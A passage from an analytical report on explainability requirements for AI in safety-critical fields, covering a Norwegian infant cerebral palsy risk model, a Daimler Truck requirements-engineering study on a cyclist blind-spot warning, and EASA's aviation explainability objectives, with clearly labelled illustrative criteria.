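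The model's past record would have helped her decide how seriously to take the 76%. In the test by Groos and colleagues, 15 of the 22 infants the model flagged had cerebral palsy. Warnings would be less reliable in the Norwegian programme, where the condition is rarer. Of 1,000 infants there, about 100 would have cerebral palsy. The model would flag 71 of them and about 53 of the other 900, so 57% of its warnings would be correct. A score of 76% is probably more reliable than the average warning, but far from a diagnosis. Low scores were more reliable, although about one in twenty of the infants the model cleared had cerebral palsy.

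### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Sporsem and colleagues use the idea of evaluative AI to explain why the graph worked. Miller (2023) introduces it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* by describing two friends who give advice. Bluster always says what you should do and then argues for it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against. Like Bluster, most explainable AI recommends an answer and then justifies it. A user who finds the justification unconvincing gets little help in judging the alternatives. Users may also fixate on the recommendation, or ignore it because they distrust machines.

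Miller's example of the alternative is a system for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses without choosing between them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it. The doctor can then examine the other candidates in the same way. Miller recommends this approach for important, infrequent decisions, when a person is accountable for the outcome and has time to explore.

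Sporsem and colleagues turn the idea into a type of software requirement. An "evaluative requirement" specifies what evidence a system must present and what users must be able to do with it to test their own hypotheses against the system's output. A display that meets this requirement has to help experts work out whether they agree with the model's answer, even if it never explains how the model reached it, whereas a recommend-and-defend explanation only has to account for the answer.

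The Norwegian graph fits this definition better than it fits Miller's original idea. The system still gives a single answer, the total risk, and the graph presents no evidence against it. The graph adds only a list of places to look, and the clinicians supply the evidence themselves. This suited people who already settled disagreements by replaying videos, but a parent or an untrained doctor would get much less out of it.

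Validators also need measurable acceptance criteria, which an evaluative requirement such as "Clinicians must be able to compare the prediction with their own assessment" does not provide. Sporsem and colleagues leave such criteria to future research, but a hospital could write its own. For example, it might require clinicians to find and replay every high-risk passage within five minutes, and then to state correctly what the graph does not show.

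The team probably couldn't have written such a criterion at the start, because the clinicians discovered what they wanted only by using the system. Sporsem and colleagues point out that research favouring interviews for this purpose had not tested observation. Their study is a good argument for observation when expertise is hard to put into words, but it doesn't show that interviews would fail once clinicians had a working prototype to talk about.

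### Trust is not accuracy

The study provides reasonable evidence that three clinicians came to use the predictions and trusted them enough to look again when they disagreed with one, but no evidence that their decisions became more accurate. Sporsem and colleagues do not report which of the nine infants later developed cerebral palsy, and at the programme's usual rate only about one would have. Without those outcomes, we can't tell whether the closer follow-up of infant 8 may have caught a real case early or worried a family unnecessarily.

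Two of the paper's four authors, Lars Adde and Inga Strümke, were also informants in the study, and Adde, the hospital and the university may profit if the system is sold. Sporsem and Stine Rasdal Finserås collected and analysed the data without Adde and Strümke, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

Experiments elsewhere give mixed support to the idea that people decide better with evidence than with a recommendation. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked members of the public to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Some participants got a recommendation, some got evidence for and against, and one group could call up the evidence when they wanted it, as Miller proposes. This evaluative version did not significantly improve their estimates, and participants engaged with the evidence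 only superficially. An earlier experiment on house prices, which Kornowicz discusses, found an improvement. We can't infer much from either experiment about specialists who will have to answer for a diagnosis.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more relevant experiment, which gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments in advance.

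| What the physicians saw | Optimal decisions |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

None of the three formats was significantly better than no advice, but showing a single recommendation did significantly better than showing options to avoid. It did so even though physicians who always followed the recommendations would have made optimal decisions only 31.8% of the time. When a recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment, and a few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Infant 8's score had a similar effect on Hanne. The experiment did not give physicians evidence for and against each option, so it isn't a full test of evaluative AI, but it does count against assuming that less direct advice works better.

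Clinicians' confidence is a poor measure of their accuracy. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for medical images, describes a study in which ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound scans. Explanations made the clinicians more confident but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model, and some of them performed worse. A hospital could find out whether the Norwegian graph helps by using the before-and-after test that Bergomi and colleagues suggest and checking the assessments against each child's diagnosis years later. It would need about 500 infants to get fifty confirmed cases.

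### Engineers and validators still need to look inside

The clinicians didn't need an explanation of how the model worked, partly because they had another way to judge each infant. An engineer can't tell from a graph of risk scores whether the model is responding to the infant's movements or to a flaw in the recordings, and a validator has to judge how it will behave with infants nobody has filmed yet. Miller also accepts that conventional explanations remain useful for verification and regulation.

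The same research group had already tested such explanations in *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2024). The paper examined two feature attribution methods, CAM and Grad-CAM, which score each body point by its contribution to the predicted risk. To measure faithfulness, the researchers moved selected points by 1% of the infant's height and recorded how far the prediction changed. Moving the points that a faithful explanation ranks as important should change the prediction a lot, while moving the others should change it little.

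| Change in prediction after moving | CAM | Grad-CAM | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points ranked important | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Points ranked unimportant | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

The figures combine results for different numbers of moved points. Both methods beat a random ranking, although not by much for the important points. The researchers tested the methods only on infants whom the model had classified correctly, so the test doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful when the model is wrong, which is when a validator would need them most.

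A more serious problem is that the highlighted body parts may not be the ones that most affect the predicted risk. In a later experiment, described in *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2025) changed how fast parts of the stick figure moved. In high-risk windows, both attribution methods ranked the head and nearby points as most important, but changing their speed left the predicted risk at about 0.89. Speeding up the rest of the body lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.15 in the CAM test. Some of this difference is to be expected because the rest of the body includes many more points, and the researchers say their method may not capture head movements well. Even so, a clinician who saw the infant's head marked in red could have drawn the wrong conclusion. The plain graph avoided this problem because it didn't show which body parts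 mattered.

The experiment also showed that slower arm and leg movements generally raised the predicted risk, so engineers and validators might reasonably check whether a drowsy infant or a jerky phone video would produce a false alarm. Groos and colleagues had tested the model only on videos from a standard camera set-up and said it still needed testing on home recordings.

According to Norwegian SciTech News' *When a baby's small movements have big consequences* (2026), Adde's start-up, In-Motion Technologies, also has to explain to regulators how the system reaches its predictions as part of getting it approved. In January 2026 the company had two employees and a mock-up and was looking for investors. The team was still working on the interface in June, when Adde, Finserås and colleagues presented it at a European conference on childhood disability in *Towards early automated detection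 of cerebral palsy* (2026).

The mock-up keeps the five-second risk scores but lets a doctor see them while watching the video. In the clinic tests, Hanne and her colleagues examined the infant and made a decision before they saw any score. A doctor who sees the risk rise during a first viewing may look for signs they would otherwise have dismissed, so a validator would need to test this version separately.

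## Daimler Truck: turning explainability into requirements that can be tested

The Norwegian developers built a display without writing down what would count as a pass. Makers of safety equipment usually write requirements first, build to them and then check the product against them. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) examined how well this routine works for explainability in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*. Eight practitioners at Daimler Truck tried nine standard techniques from requirements engineering (RE), the part of software development that involves working out and writing down what a system must do. The requirements they produced were too vague to test properly.

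### A warning about the cyclist beside the truck

The practitioners worked on Active Side Guard Assist, a driver-assistance function. A driver turning right in a heavy truck can easily miss a cyclist riding beside the cab. Daimler Truck launched the function in June 2021 and says it warns the driver of moving cyclists on the passenger side and can brake the truck to a standstill at turning speeds of up to 20 km/h. In the North American version that Heavy Duty Trucking describes, a yellow triangle lights up on the pillar to the right of the windscreen when the radar detects a moving pedestrian or cyclist. The triangle turns red if the driver signals or starts a right turn.

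UN Regulation No. 151, which covers blind-spot systems of this kind, includes a test in which the information signal must come on 15 metres before the expected collision point. A truck moving at 20 km/h covers that distance in 2.7 seconds. The driver therefore has time to read a symbol but not a bar chart, whereas an engineer investigating a false alarm can take much longer.

### Nine techniques and one vague document

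Three development engineers, two product engineers, a safety engineer and two researchers took part, but no drivers, managers or legal experts did. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the research team recorded them.

The work had three steps. The first, elicitation, was finding out what people need explained. The second, specification, was writing those needs down as requirements that developers can build to. The third, validation, was checking whether the requirements meet the needs. At each step, the participants split into groups of two or three, and each group tried a different technique.

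| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Interviews | People understood explainability differently and had no shared terms |
| Elicitation | Brainstorming | A few people dominated, and explainability lost out to other topics |
| Elicitation | Task analysis (breaking work into steps) | Participants could not say where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Specification | Structured sentences | Requirements overlapped, varied in detail and were hard to test |
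| Specification | Use case diagrams (who uses which function) | Acceptance criteria were missing |
| Specification | Softgoal graphs (how one quality helps or harms another) | They showed trade-offs but became too complex to manage |
| Validation | Structured user feedback | Requirements were too vague to measure |
| Validation | Walkthroughs (going through the document together) | Requirements lacked detail and were hard to trace |
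| Validation | Compliance checking | Legal terms were ambiguous, and transparency conflicted with confidentiality |

The first difficulty was that participants interpreted the word "explanation" according to their own background and role. When they brainstormed, they kept returning to performance, safety and other familiar properties that are more concrete and easier to measure. Regulation No. 151 specifies 15 metres for the warning signal, but engineers had no comparable figure for an explanation.

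The participants and researchers then merged everyone's results into one document, which newly mixed groups turned into specifications. Suppose the document had said, "The driver must understand the warning." A practised requirements writer can turn this into "The system shall provide an understandable warning", which sounds more official but adds no information. A validator still doesn't know how quickly the driver has to understand the warning or what they should be able to do as a result. Without a stated test, the participants had little to check besides the wording. Habiba and colleagues found that many validation discussions were about wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone make a decision.

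Compliance checking was the only technique that explicitly addressed regulation. The participants struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask and no measurable criteria to use. In aviation, by contrast, a regulator has written explainability criteria.

Habiba and colleagues call their results preliminary. The results come from the first of three planned phases, and the team has yet to develop and test its improved method. Only two or three people tried each technique, all from one company, and the "user feedback" came from two development engineers and a researcher. The validation groups never received a well-written set of requirements, so we can't tell whether their techniques would have worked with one. The study also didn't include an ordinary requirement, such as a braking distance, for comparison, and some of the difficulty may have come from using unfamiliar techniques.

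Even so, vagueness at the start plausibly caused much of the trouble at the end, because every later group worked from the same document. The confusion over terms also extends beyond Daimler Truck. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, some of the same researchers interviewed 14 machine-learning practitioners from 11 companies. The practitioners also had diverse views of explainability, and the researchers concluded that industry had no standard framework for dealing with it.

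### A sentence with four blanks

In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues had already observed that it is often unclear what people mean when they demand explainability. A non-functional requirement concerns a quality of the system, such as speed or security, rather than a particular function. In the long term, they wanted a standard process for certifying software as explainable, so they needed a definition that someone could check software against.

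*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates the definition in formal notation. As a template for a requirement, it is roughly that the system must be explainable to [a group of people], in [a context], with respect to [an aspect] of [the thing to be explained]. An explanation qualifies only if it makes any representative of the group understand that aspect. A representative is someone with the background knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so an explanation for truck drivers can't assume a degree in statistics.

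The definition does not specify where the explanation must come from. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), by two members of the same team, says the source could be the system itself, another system or a human expert. The trusted engineer whom Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees wanted to consult would therefore count as a source, as long as they were available when someone needed an explanation.

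Filling in the blanks does not guarantee a testable requirement. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements in a Medical Information Systems Context* (Kücherer, Gerasch and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar sentence template to software that recognises which stage a surgical operation has reached. The original requirement asked for "meaningful error messages". In the revised version, a surgeon wants a visual explanation of the error "in an intuitive and understandable framework". The revision specifies who the explanation is for and what it should explain, but two surgeons could still disagree about whether the same screen is intuitive. A single analyst, working on one project, applied the method to 14 candidate requirements in five and a quarter hours, including the introduction, and found it useful.

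Leue and colleagues try to close this gap by adding two conditions to the definition. The information must be provably correct and must measurably help the person understand. A company can check the second condition by testing with real users. The first is harder to meet because the explanation has to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and Leue and colleagues concede that models of the surroundings always simplify. A system that has learned from data to recognise cyclists probably has no such model, so a validator would have to settle for a measured error rate.

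*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) applies formal logic to a simplified hiring system in which an applicant gets an offer only by matching the recruiter's preferences. In the explainable version, the applicant sees those preferences after the decision. In the other, the preferences stay hidden, and the applicant knows only that something should have been different. The applicant can't guarantee an offer in either version, so a test of outcomes alone would miss the difference. A formal requirement can state what information the applicant must be able to obtain, but checking whether real applicants understand it still requires testing with people.

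### Four criteria for the same truck

The criteria below are illustrative. Their numbers are invented, and neither Köhl and colleagues nor Daimler Truck wrote them. The example follows the 2019 template and adds an acceptance criterion for each person. Because people vary, each criterion sets a pass rate instead of requiring everyone to succeed every time. The example assumes a more elaborate display than the real triangle, with separate symbols for a cyclist, a pedestrian and an unidentified object.

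| Explainable to whom | In what context | Which aspect of what | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | At a desk after a test drive | The cause of a false or missed warning | Engineers trace at least 18 of 20 planted faults to the right component, within an hour each |
| Validator | Reviewing recorded drives before release | Whether the symbol on the display matches what the software had identified | The symbol matches in at least 99 of 100 warnings |
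| Manager | Deciding whether to approve the function | The limits of the function as a whole | After reading a two-page summary, the manager correctly answers at least 9 of 10 questions about when the function will not warn or brake |
| Driver | Turning right at up to 20 km/h | The type of road user beside the truck | In a simulator, drivers correctly say "cyclist" or "pedestrian" within one second in at least 95 of 100 warnings |

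One question for the manager might be whether the function brakes during a turn at 30 km/h. It doesn't, and a manager who thinks it does could approve a misleading sales brochure or driver-training course.

The engineer and the manager can each have their own document, so their criteria cause no conflict. The validator's and driver's criteria conflict because both apply to the symbol on the display. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 warnings, the software has detected a moving object 15 metres before the collision point but can't yet tell what it is. If the display shows the symbol for an unidentified object in those cases, it matches the software's findings in all 100 warnings and passes the validator's test. But drivers who rely on the display can name the road user in only 90 cases, which fails the driver's test.

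The designers could show the cyclist symbol whenever the software is unsure. If 8 of the 10 unidentified objects are cyclists, drivers can give the right answer in up to 98 cases and pass. But the symbol matches what the software had identified in only 90 cases, so the validator has to reject the design. Waiting until the software is certain might satisfy both criteria, but some warnings would come too late for the 15-metre rule.

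Sheh and Monteath describe a similar conflict in general terms in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026, first published in 2018). Accident investigation and legal compliance need the system's true reasons. But for someone using a service robot, they argue, a plausible explanation of what the robot did may be better than the true one if the person will understand or accept it. This argument is less convincing for a truck, where a driver who looks for a cyclist because of a guess on the display may overlook a pedestrian.

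It would be better to change the driver's criterion. Drivers have to stop for both cyclists and pedestrians, so they only need to know that someone is there and on which side. The new test could require drivers to notice the warning and point to the correct side within one second in 95 of 100 cases. A plain triangle might pass, and because it doesn't show the type of road user, a validator couldn't find that it showed the wrong one. If the team wrote both criteria down early, it would discover the conflict before anyone had designed the three symbols.

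A more insistent warning, such as a loud voice saying "cyclist on your right", could do well in a simulator and still fail on the road. Intense warnings risk annoying drivers, who may then switch the system off, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Blind Spot Information System for the Detection of Bicycles*, a summary of a UN working document. The manager might therefore reasonably ask for another criterion based on how many drivers still have the warning switched on after three months.

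### Interviews, focus groups and a survey

The driver's original criterion in this example was wrong because it rested on a guess about what drivers need to know. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, compared three ways of asking people instead: 18 interviews, two focus groups of six people each, and an online survey with 188 usable responses. The participants worked for a large German IT consulting company and answered questions about its web-based personnel software.

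The experiment also tested a checklist of possible explanation needs, with categories such as system behaviour, privacy and the user interface. One focus group and half the interviewees saw it from the start. The others, including everyone in the survey, first answered freely and saw the checklist afterwards. Their results were as follows:

| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
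| Participants | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Different needs per person, before the checklist | 3.2 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Different needs per person, including those added after the checklist | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Different needs per hour of staff time, before the checklist | 5.9 | 12.7 | 9.2 |
| Total different needs, including those added after the checklist | 27 | 133 | 364 |

Interviews produced the most needs per person and per hour, while the survey produced the most overall. Interviewees who saw the checklist from the start named an average of 11.7 needs each, compared with 14.8 for those who saw it later. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that an early checklist may limit creativity. The methods uncovered largely different needs. Only 25 came up in both the interviews and the survey when the checklist came later, so a company that used just one method would probably miss many of them. The researchers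 recommend combining surveys with interviews if resources allow.

The differences between interviews and the other methods are large, but the experiment included no significance tests, and each version of the focus group was run with only one group. Members knew each other well in only one of the two groups. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished, and the researchers then excluded irrelevant answers. The people who remained may have been unusually interested in the subject.

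The number of needs is also a doubtful measure of success. The researchers describe a "why-not mentality", in which people say they want an explanation when asked because they see no harm in having one. An interviewee who lists 15 needs may care about only two, and a truck display that tried to meet all 15 would be dangerous. The experiment counted the needs people named, but a team writing acceptance criteria also has to find out which ones affect a decision.

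### Why interviews worked in the experiment but not in the Norwegian clinic

The German employees discussed ordinary office software that their company already used. They also had three minutes to use it and a short introduction to explanation needs just before the questions. They could describe any screen that had puzzled them. The Trondheim clinicians had never used the system they were discussing, and their own skill was hard to put into words.

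The two projects also had different standards for success. In the experiment, every distinct need counted, however minor. The Norwegian developers had to decide which display to build, and a long list of wishes would probably have helped them less than watching the clinicians did. The experiment did not include observation, so we can't tell from it whether watching the German employees would have worked better than interviewing them.

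The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest choosing a method according to what people already know. Since 2016, Daimler Truck has offered an earlier version of Side Guard Assist that warned but did not brake. Drivers who have used it for years could probably explain in an interview which warnings confuse them. They would be much less reliable about a display they had never seen, and a team designing one would do better to watch drivers use a prototype in a simulator.

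### Asking about a situation instead of an explanation

A team that needs answers before it has a prototype can interview people about scenarios, as Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) did in *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* According to Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, the researchers presented 16 stakeholders with situations from safety-critical nuclear work and asked what information they would want. They then compared the answers with the way people explain things to one another.

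This approach avoids the problem that delayed the Daimler Truck group, because nobody has to agree on what an explanation is. A researcher could tell a truck driver, "The truck has just braked by itself and you can't see anyone. What do you want to know?" The answer would probably be more useful than a reply to "What explanations do you need?" The situation would still be hypothetical, though, and drivers in a quiet interview room may ask for more information than they could absorb in traffic.

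Scenarios can also show that two roles need explanations produced in different ways. Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a robot that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. Its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, and the robot can answer from its records that it detected an obstacle on the way to B. A safety inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a waste drum. The robot may never have tried to go there, so it can't rely on its records. It has to simulate the instruction without moving and report which rule prevents it.

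If engineers built only a log of past decisions, it would meet the operator's needs but not the inspector's. Luckcuck and colleagues had proposed the robot but not yet built it, but the same distinction applies to the truck. A driver asks why it has just braked, while a validator asks whether it would brake for a cyclist in heavy rain. If the team learns this early, it can include a way to test the truck's response to invented situations from the start instead of having to add one just before approval.

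### A checklist for writing the requirement

Once a team knows what someone needs, it still has to write a requirement that others can implement and test. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents a guideline for this, developed from existing literature, three interviews with developers and a survey of 20 practitioners. The guideline lists ten properties of a good explainability requirement, including clarity, completeness and verifiability. According to the guideline, a verifiable requirement should give measurable criteria, such as a time or a percentage, and avoid words like "user-friendly".

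The team also built a tool that guides the writer through repeated drafting, checking and revising. A language model drafts a requirement from a description of the need, often a complaint in an app review. It then scores the draft from 1 to 4 on each property and suggests changes, which the writer can accept, edit or ignore.

In a test with six practitioners, the average time to write a requirement fell from 1 minute 51 seconds by hand to 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool. Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the tool probably saves a little time. Eighteen developers then rated how well written the requirements were and how easy they would be to implement, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the two methods. The practitioners used the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment didn't test whether the guideline itself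 improves requirements.

The guideline also didn't prevent the kind of vagueness that the Daimler Truck group couldn't overcome. One requirement written with the tool was that a mathematics app should provide explanations to make its interface "easier to understand", with tooltips and clear error messages as suggestions. It didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check that they had worked. The tool used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A newer model would probably write a better sentence, but it couldn't reliably identify what had confused the user if the original complaint left that out.

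Obaidi and colleagues left correctness off their list for a similar reason, although the practitioners they surveyed had ranked it among the most important properties. A requirement is correct if it describes what the person needs, and nobody can tell that from the text alone. The criterion that truck drivers must distinguish cyclists from pedestrians within one second would do well on most of the ten properties. People would notice its flaw only when they asked a driver or tried to satisfy the validator as well.

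## Aviation: separate explainability criteria for certifiers and for crews

Unlike the engineers at Daimler Truck, companies that want to put machine learning into a European cockpit or air traffic control centre have a regulator's criteria for a good explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts Europe's aviation safety rules, published 19 objectives for explainability in March 2024, in Issue 2 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Nine cover explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, and the other ten cover explanations for pilots, controllers and other end users.

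The company applying for approval has to show that it meets the objectives. It does most of this work while designing and testing the system, but it also has to arrange for data to be recorded throughout the system's working life.

### Usable now, but not yet binding

EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still apply these objectives to a particular aircraft project through a document called a Certification Review Item.

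The binding framework is still a proposal. EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 in November 2025, and its page for the notice describes detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency wants systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* says the proposal requires explanations for end users to take account of relevance, validity, detail and timing, all of which are also in the concept paper. Companies must also tell users when they are dealing with AI. Waller's slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show the agency moving an objective about interaction with AI from its ethics assessment into explainability.

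*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet answered them in September. A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds systems that learn by trial and error, systems that reason from logic, and operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

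### Four groups of people, two kinds of explanation

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results. The definition also requires appropriate detail and timing, so a correct explanation that reaches a pilot too late does not qualify.

The concept paper lists four groups who need explanations of a system: its developers, its certifiers, its end users, and the investigators who later analyse what it did. Managers are not a separate group, although an airline's management has to monitor the system's safety. EASA combines developers, certifiers and investigators into one audience because they all want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. End users want explanations that suit their current task.

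*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) attributes three kinds of explainability to EASA, including a separate one for after operation. EASA's paper has only two, but the misreading is understandable because an engineer can rerun the model with different inputs, whereas an accident investigator may have only the data someone chose to record.

### Inside a diversion assistant

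EASA mentions a cognitive assistant that suggests where to divert a flight. In an example invented for this report, fog closes an airliner's destination, and the crew must choose between airport A, 20 minutes away, and airport B, 35 minutes away. The assistant recommends B.

The first nine objectives concern what engineers, certifiers and investigators can find out about that recommendation. The last column is this report's assessment of what a reviewer could do with each objective, since EASA does not sort them by how measurable they are.

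| Objective | What the company should do | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explanations, with their roles and expertise | Read the list |
| EXP-02 | State what each of them needs explained | Judgement |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs | Judgement |
| EXP-04 | Give a level of confidence with the output | Measure |
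| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions the system was designed for | Measure, once someone sets limits |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Measure, once someone sets limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | Measure |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of this monitoring | Inspect the records |
| EXP-09 | Record what is needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and make it retrievable | Reconstruct a test flight |

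Certifiers of conventional software can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains, this doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data. Nobody can point to the number inside the network that implements "avoid short runways". EASA therefore relies on "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, training and testing. It considers explainability impractical without these checks.

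Suppose the diversion assistant learned from past flights, and crews had often chosen B because the airline has a maintenance base there. The model may now favour B even when A is safer. Under EXP-02, explanations should help engineers and certifiers detect this kind of leftover bias. A feature attribution method might reveal it by showing that the maintenance base raised B's ranking. EASA lists methods under EXP-03 as illustrations, and most are for networks that interpret images. The assistant's maker would therefore have to choose and justify its own method.

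EXP-04 is easier to test. If the assistant attaches 90% confidence to 1,000 recommendations, a panel of experienced pilots should agree with about 900 of them. For EXP-05, EASA asks for monitoring of the inputs' distribution as well as their ranges, because the assistant may never have encountered some combinations of permitted values in training, such as a strong crosswind with a low fuel load.

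Airlines use the records required by EXP-09 to monitor whether their crews are using the assistant safely, manufacturers use them to look for changes in performance, and investigators use them to reconstruct events after an accident. For investigators, the records have to include the sequence of inputs and outputs and show where communication between crew and system broke down. That may mean recording the crew's voices or taking images of their actions. An airborne system also needs a memory unit that can survive a crash.

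### What the crew sees

The other ten objectives apply to the explanation in the cockpit.

| Objective | What the company should do | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Decide what explanation each relevant output needs | Judgement |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Test with crews, but EASA sets no pass mark |
| EXP-12 | Define explanations that help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | Test with crews, but EASA sets no pass mark |
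| EXP-13 | Set the amount of detail to suit the task, situation, expertise and trust | Judgement |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, where the system allows customisation | Try the control |
| EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation appears | Measure the delay, but judge whether it is acceptable |
| EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation or more detail | Try the control |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | EASA gives no method |
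| EXP-18 | Train users to respond to warnings about unfamiliar conditions or low confidence | Read the procedures and test crews |
| EXP-19 | Warn users about unsafe operating conditions in time to act | Measure the delay, but judge whether it is acceptable |

For EXP-12, EASA suggests that an explanation include the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it considered, any trade-offs it made and the sources of its data. The diversion screen might show that B has a longer runway and a much weaker crosswind, that the aircraft has enough fuel to reach it, and that the weather report is ten minutes old. In an emergency, the crew might see only the runway and wind, but on a quiet flight they could ask for the rest. If the wind exceeded the range in which the assistant had been tested, a warning would appear, and the crew would follow the procedure they had learned for choosing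 an airport without the assistant.

The crew would find these reasons for choosing B sensible. But if the maintenance base actually decided the recommendation, the explanation would be plausible but not faithful. The objective that should prevent this, EXP-17, is one of the vaguest, because EASA asks the company to ensure validity without suggesting how to demonstrate it.

The development objectives can help here because EASA lets a company reuse its EXP-03 methods for the crew's explanations. A certifier could also ask the company to rerun the model with equal winds at A and B. If the assistant still recommends B just as strongly, the crosswind was probably not an important reason and should not be at the top of the crew's screen.

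Some explanations don't have to appear on a screen, because pilots learn enough in training about how a system works to work out the reason for its behaviour themselves. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability". An explanation can also come after the event if the crew has no time to read it sooner. But if a system can lower the undercarriage by itself, the crew should know beforehand because this changes how the aircraft flies.

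### More authority, more explanation, until the crew is gone

How much the end user needs explained depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA's concept paper sets out six levels:

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: supports the user without changing the job | A display that detects nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
| 1B: helps the user decide | The diversion assistant | Enough to support the decision |
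| 2A: carries out agreed tasks under oversight | Automatic set-up for landing | Enough to cooperate with the system |
| 2B: works out plans with the user | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate a plan |
| 3A: acts alone, but the user can override it | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B: acts without a user | A fully autonomous flight | None |

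In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) has since described a Level 0 for systems that process information but have neither direct contact with an end user nor a link to a decision.

EASA expects the development objectives to apply at all levels from 1 to 3. How strictly they apply depends mainly on how serious a failure would be. Aviation engineers grade aircraft system components from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). For now, EASA will not accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, in components graded A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at grade D. These limits apply however good the applicant's explanation is.

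At Level 3B, there is no crew to receive explanations, so engineers and certifiers have to find problems that a pilot might have noticed in flight.

### Confidence is easier to measure than understanding

Most of the measurable objectives concern monitoring and recording. A company could meet EXP-04 to EXP-09 with an accurate confidence score, working alarms and a sturdy recorder, even if its pilots misunderstood every recommendation.

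EASA specifies who needs an explanation and in what context, but omits the pass mark included in the Daimler Truck section's requirements template. A company could set one with a simulator test. Crews would face 40 diversions, and the assistant would recommend an unsuitable airport in ten of them. Half the crews would see the explanation with the recommendation, and half would see only the recommendation. The explanation would pass if the crews who saw it rejected more of the bad recommendations than the other crews did, without rejecting more of the good ones.

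It is reasonable for EASA not to set a single time limit, because the same guidance covers cockpit assistants and software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. A limit that suited one would be useless for the other. But someone has to choose a limit for each project. EASA recommends early, non-binding discussions between authorities and applicants to avoid late surprises in certification, and these would be a good time to agree on the simulator test.

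### What researchers and pilots object to

Researchers complain that the objectives are ahead of the methods for meeting them. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA describes what developers must achieve but gives no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use. Werner makes this criticism about defining the conditions a system is designed for, but it applies equally to EXP-17.

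EASA's concept paper acknowledges that current technology may not meet some of the objectives and that explanation methods are still being researched. EASA limits machine learning to less critical components and allows for extra safeguards where a company can't fully explain a "black box" model. It is also funding research and following work on an industry standard, ED-324, which *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* lists as due in December 2026.

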